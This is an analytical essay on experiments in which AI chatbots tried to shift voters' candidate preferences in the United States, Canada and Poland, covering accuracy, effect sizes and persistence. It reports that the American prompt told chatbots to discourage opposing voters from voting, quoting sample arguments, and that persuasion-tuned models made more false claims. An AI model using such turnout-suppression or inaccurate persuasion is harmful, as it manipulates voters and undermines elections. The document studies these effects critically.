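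Lin and colleagues validated the method in two ways. On 207 articles that a Facebook algorithm had flagged for checking, Perplexity's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, whose ratings correlated at only 0.62 with one another. The team also showed 801 Democrats and Republicans 80 statements from the American experiment, along with Perplexity's assessments. For every statement, they agreed with the assessment on average. That is reassuring about the American gap, although people who see a verdict before giving their own may be inclined to agree with it.

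None of this validation used Canadian or Polish material. A model that checks American claims well may be less reliable on Polish politics, where it must search different sources and judge claims made in Polish. The Canadian gap is small enough that a slight scoring bias could produce it. The Polish gap is harder to dismiss, but people who know Polish politics still need to check it.

The experiments showed no association between a chatbot's accuracy and its persuasiveness. The right-leaning chatbots were about as persuasive as their rivals despite their lower accuracy scores. In the non-personalized condition in Poland, the accuracy gap between the two chatbots grew to 11.7 points, but the treatment effect barely changed.

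This does not show that accuracy is irrelevant to persuasion, because the team did not assign it at random. Accuracy depended on the candidate, the issue and what the participant wrote, which could each also affect how much someone was persuaded. For example, if chatbots made more errors on issues where people were easier to persuade, the errors could look harmless or even helpful to persuasion. One referee proposed testing this directly by deliberately adding or removing false claims, but the team left that for future work.

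According to Vargiu and Nai's summary, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models that gave the most information were the most persuasive and also made the most errors. A version tuned for maximum persuasion moved opinion by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed, but it was less accurate. Participants in a short conversation have little chance to check what they read, so a false statistic may persuade them as well as a true one. A campaign that optimised its chatbot only for persuasion could therefore make it less accurate without instructing it to lie.

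## Why the effects were larger than in the United States, and how general they are

The American treatment effect was 2.88 points (95% interval 2.02 to 3.74), based on 2,306 people. The Canadian and Polish effects were 10.05 and 9.94 points, each about 3.5 times as large. The gap is too large to be due to chance. But the team also changed the experiment between 2024 and 2025, which may account for some of the gap.

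The effects were also larger in Canada than in the United States when measured by vote choice, so the difference between the countries is not an artifact of the preference scale. Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to name Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump one, and the corresponding gap for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada, the gaps were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for Poilievre.

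### Comparing policy conversations only

In the American experiment, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned about half the participants to discuss a personal quality of the candidates, such as integrity or charisma, rather than a policy issue. The conversations about personal qualities were less persuasive. Everyone in Canada and Poland discussed a policy issue, so it is fairer to compare their results with those from the American policy conversations alone.

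The supplement does not list that figure, but it can be calculated from the published regression. The split was nearly even (1,163 policy conversations and 1,143 about personality), so the variable for the topic is close to +1 for policy and −1 for personality. Its interaction with the chatbot's candidate has a coefficient of 0.93, which gives

$$\text{policy effect} \approx 2.88 + 0.93 \approx 3.8$$

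with an interval of roughly 2.6 to 5.0. The effect for personality was just under 2. On this comparison, the Canadian and Polish effects were about 2.6 times the American one, although the standard errors allow anything from about 1.7 to 4 times. The authors' replies to referees are inconsistent on this point. They call the difference "an order of magnitude" in one passage and two to three times in another, and the second description is much closer.

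That leaves about six points to explain (interval 3.4 to 9.0 for Canada and 2.7 to 9.6 for Poland).

### An instruction to discourage voting

The American prompt also instructed the chatbot to make participants who favoured the rival candidate less likely to vote, as well as trying to win them over. The later prompts left out the instruction to reduce turnout. The American prompt suggested arguments for staying at home, for instance that a single vote won't change the result or that abstaining is a form of protest.

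Nai and Vargiu pointed out in their second report that this instruction could produce a mixed message. In one published sample, the chatbot praised Trump's Supreme Court appointments to a participant who cared about the courts, and in the same message offered to explore "why your vote might not significantly impact the outcome". The authors accepted the point, writing in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that they had expected the instruction to be maximally effective, but that it may have been counterproductive.

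The instruction to lower turnout did not work. Harris supporters rated their chance of voting 0.4 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump supporters rated theirs 0.2 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris one, though neither change differed significantly from zero. The instruction could still have weakened the chatbot's case for its candidate, and it applied only to opposed voters, who had the most room to move toward that candidate.

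If the instruction in the American experiment halved the chatbots' effect, the American policy figure would have been about 7.6 points without it, which is inside both the Canadian and the Polish intervals. If the instruction made no difference, the whole six-point gap remains. The team did not randomize the instruction, so there is no way to tell which is closer to the truth. This explanation deserves more attention than the political ones because it would be the easiest to test, by running the American experiment again without the instruction.

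### Timing, models and search

Other differences in set-up seem less likely to explain the gap, and some should have made the American effect larger. For example, the American chatbots could search the internet, which should have helped them persuade if it made any difference.

The mix of models does not explain the gap either. Chatbots running on GPT alone produced effects of 11.0 points in Canada and 7.6 in Poland, both well above the 3.8 points in the United States. The GPT versions may have differed, though, and a newer one could be somewhat more persuasive.

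The American conversations took place between 22 August and 5 September 2024, at least two months before election day. The Canadian and Polish ones were held in the last week or two before the vote, when more people had probably made up their minds. The timing therefore makes the larger effects in Canada and Poland more surprising, unless voters listen more closely when they are about to decide.

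The American participants came from two online panels, Prolific and CloudResearch Connect. Regular survey takers may differ between countries' panels in ways that the background questions do not capture. These differences could have raised or lowered the effects.

### What voters already knew

The main political explanation proposed for the smaller effects in the United States is that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. By 2024, Trump had served a term as president and was running for the third time. A chatbot that persuades with facts would have less effect on people who already know them.

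One American result fits this idea. According to 404 Media, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.51 points. Harris had become the nominee only weeks earlier, so the pro-Harris chatbot probably had more new material. But a general drift towards Harris would also have produced this pattern.

The Canadian and Polish results offer another rough test of whether unfamiliarity made persuasion easier. Carney had never held elected office before 2025 and Nawrocki was running for the first time, whereas Poilievre had led his party since 2022 and Trzaskowski had run for president in 2020. If the theory were right, the chatbots for the two newcomers might have done better, but all four moved people by about five points. The results therefore don't support the theory, though the test is weak because a chatbot could also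 tell people unfamiliar things about its candidate's opponent.

### Parties and polarisation

Another possible explanation, added to the paper after an anonymous referee asked about it, is that AI persuasion works differently in two-party and multi-party systems. With more parties to choose from, voters may be less attached to any one of them.

Canada fits this theory poorly. The World Press Institute's *Trump's return gave Canada a two-party system but will it last* describes the 2025 campaign as a two-party race and perhaps the most American-style one the country has had. The Liberals and Conservatives together won 85% of the vote, while the top two candidates in the first round in Poland won 61%. If the number of serious contenders mattered much, the Canadian effect should have been closer to the American one, but it was almost identical to the Polish one. The theory can hold only if the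 effect depends on a habit of switching parties, which Canadians could keep through one unusual election.

The same referee suggested polarisation as an explanation. In a Science commentary, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle (2025) also notes that the chatbots were least effective in the highly polarised United States. Poland complicates this explanation, since many observers regard its politics as sharply polarised too.

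The gap with the United States is just as visible among opposed voters, who had plenty of room to move on the scale. They moved an estimated 8 to 12 points in Canada and Poland, or slightly less if supporters moved too, compared with 3.9 and 1.5 in the United States. Polarisation could reduce the effect by leaving people at the ends of the scale, where supporters have no room to move, but this can't be the main reason for the gap.

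Polarisation might also make people hold their views more firmly, and the regressions seem to support this. Prior preference and the assigned conditions together account for 94% of the variation in Americans' second answers, compared with 80% in Canada and 79% in Poland. Nearly all of this comes from prior preference. Judging by the standard errors, a typical American's second answer was about 10 points away from the regression's prediction, compared with about 18 or 19 points for Canadians and Poles.

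These percentages can't show whether American preferences were more fixed before anyone talked to a chatbot, because the second answers also reflect the chatbot's effect. Suppose one Canadian in ten moved 50 points towards the chatbot's candidate and nobody else moved. The average change would be five points, about what the team found, and the uneven movement alone would account for the extra scatter. A better measure would be how much people's answers vary when they talk to a chatbot about something other than politics, but none of the three election experiments included such a group.

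Polarisation may also explain an American result with a different kind of chatbot. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto's arts and science faculty, describes a bot that Semra Sevi's team built to teach young people about parties. In a study of 2,000 participants close to the 2024 election, the bot increased knowledge but did not strengthen attachment to a party. Sevi suggested that polarised American politics may have put young people off aligning with either side. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the bot informed people rather than arguing for a candidate.

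### Americans do change their minds on other questions

The team's smaller American study suggests that effects were smaller in the United States because the presidential race was hard to influence, rather than because Americans were. In the Massachusetts experiment, run in the week before the 2024 election, strong opponents of the psychedelics measure ended 14.8 points more favourable than the control group after talking to a chatbot that supported it (6.0 to 23.7). Strong supporters ended 5.6 points less favourable after talking to one that opposed it (2.3 to 8.9). Among everyone else, those who talked to the supporting chatbot ended 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to the opposing one (17.0 to 28.5).

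Other American experiments also found large effects. Chen and colleagues found shifts of 10 to 20 percentage points on the minimum wage and college tuition. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that chatbots reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points in a representative American sample, and that the change lasted a month. It also found a significant reduction on immigration, a well-known and controversial subject.

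Neither a general American resistance to chatbots nor national polarisation is enough to explain the small presidential effect. The explanation has to involve something specific to that contest or that experiment. The Massachusetts study can't narrow it down further, because it differed from the presidential experiment in three ways that would each tend to make the effect larger. Voters knew less about psychedelics than about Trump, the question had no party label, and the chatbot had no instruction to discourage voting.

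The effect was small in the United States and large in Canada and Poland, so any feature that sets the American experiment apart will appear to explain the gap. Adding a fourth country would help only a little. Experiments within one country would be more useful. They could, for instance, assign the discouraging instruction at random, or compare a famous candidate with an obscure one in elections held on the same day.

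### Which results recur

All six chatbots in the three elections moved voters' preferences towards their candidate. In each country, opposed voters moved further than supporters, and the chatbot for the right-leaning candidate scored lower for accuracy. The consistent direction is strong evidence that the basic effect is not specific to one election. The larger movement among opposed voters is less informative, because regression to the mean and supporters' limited room to move up the scale would produce some of it in any election.

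The effect on people's stated chance of voting may have been as large in Canada as in the United States, but the Canadian experiment was smaller and could have missed it. In the United States, supporters who talked to their own candidate's chatbot rated their chance of voting significantly higher than those who talked to the rival's, by 2.2 points among Trump supporters and 2.1 points among Harris supporters. Neither Canadian difference was significant, but the confidence intervals include two points.

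Argyle contrasts shifts of roughly ten points on issues with smaller, less consistent shifts on candidates. The Canadian and Polish results fit this pattern better than their headline figures suggest, because each chatbot moved people by only about five points.

All of this evidence on candidates comes from one team using closely related prompts. The large study of political issues by Hackenburg and colleagues tested people in the United Kingdom, but Lin and Rand also co-wrote it. The work by Walter and by Chen and colleagues is more independent, but it supports only the claim that chatbots can change political opinions, not that they can change which candidate people prefer.

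The elections were also all national contests in wealthy democracies, with extensive news coverage and a choice that the researchers could present as one leader against another. A chatbot might persuade people more easily where news is scarce, because it might have more to tell them, and less easily where models handle the local language badly. A large field of candidates would also be a challenge, as the first-round answers in Poland suggest.

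### How long the American effect lasted

The team measured persistence only in the United States. It surveyed 1,936 of the participants again between 4 October and 2 November 2024, on average 41 days after their conversation. About a third of the effect remained, according to the article, and Vargiu and Nai cite this to counter the suspicion that the initial shifts were volatile.

The figure comes from a regression that uses each person's immediate change to predict their change at follow-up, holding their starting preference constant. The coefficient was 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44), which the researchers interpret as the fraction of the effect that remained. It fell to 0.25 when they assumed that everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their starting preference.

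There is a serious problem with this method. Imagine that the chatbots persuaded nobody, and that each answer is a person's settled preference plus a little random error. The second answer would still help predict the third, because it contains information about the settled preference that the first answer missed. If the errors are equally large each time, the coefficient would be

$$\frac{r}{1+r} = \frac{0.97}{1.97} \approx 0.49$$

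where *r* is the correlation between two answers, here taken from the American regression. A method that can report 49% persistence when there was no effect to begin with can't establish that 34% persisted. Lin and colleagues ran simulations to support their approach, but these assumed that the conversation caused every change between the first and second answers, so they could not reveal the problem.

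The safer test compares the two randomly assigned groups at follow-up. On candidate preference, the difference was 26% of the original effect, or about 0.7 points, and was not statistically significant. On vote choice, the gap for Harris was still 3.0 percentage points (interval 0.4 to 5.5), almost as large as at the start, but the gap for Trump had shrunk to 0.0 (−2.6 to 2.6). Some persuasion may well have lasted, but the initial effect was so small that even 1,936 people were too few to measure what was left of it.

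A follow-up in Canada or Poland would have been much more likely to detect a lasting effect, because a quarter of a ten-point effect is easier to detect than a quarter of a three-point one. Without a follow-up, there is no good reason to assume that the same fraction of the effect lasted in either country as in the United States. A campaign that reached people in the final week would need the effect to last only a few days.

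### From paid participants to voters

Lin and colleagues paid their participants, who had agreed to join a study before they talked to the chatbot. A campaign would have to persuade voters to start the conversation, and voters who oppose its candidate, the group whose views shifted most in the study, have the least reason to do so. Lin and colleagues call this "a major challenge".

Nawrocki won the Polish run-off by about 1.8 percentage points. In the experiment, Trzaskowski's share of stated run-off votes differed by 11.4 points between people who talked to the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot and people who talked to the pro-Nawrocki one, and Nawrocki's share differed by 13.3 points. If half of each difference is attributed to the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot, a conversation with it would have improved Trzaskowski's margin by about 12 points. About 15% of voters, or roughly three million people, would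 then have needed to talk to it to close Nawrocki's lead.

That calculation assumes, in the chatbot's favor, that ordinary voters respond like paid volunteers, that the change lasts until they vote, and that the other side does nothing. If Nawrocki's campaign had reached as many people with an equally persuasive chatbot, the two effects would largely have cancelled out. In a closer election, or one decided in a few districts, a campaign would need far fewer conversations to change the result.

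Politicians already use chatbots in their election campaigns, according to Lin's *Closing the Regulatory Gap*, a version of the Mila brief with an earlier title. It may also become easier to reach voters without a campaign inviting them to talk. Argyle points out that companies are building language models into search engines, operating systems and other apps, where people already ask questions. When a voter asks such a system about a candidate, the company that runs it, rather than a party, could decide whether it takes a side.
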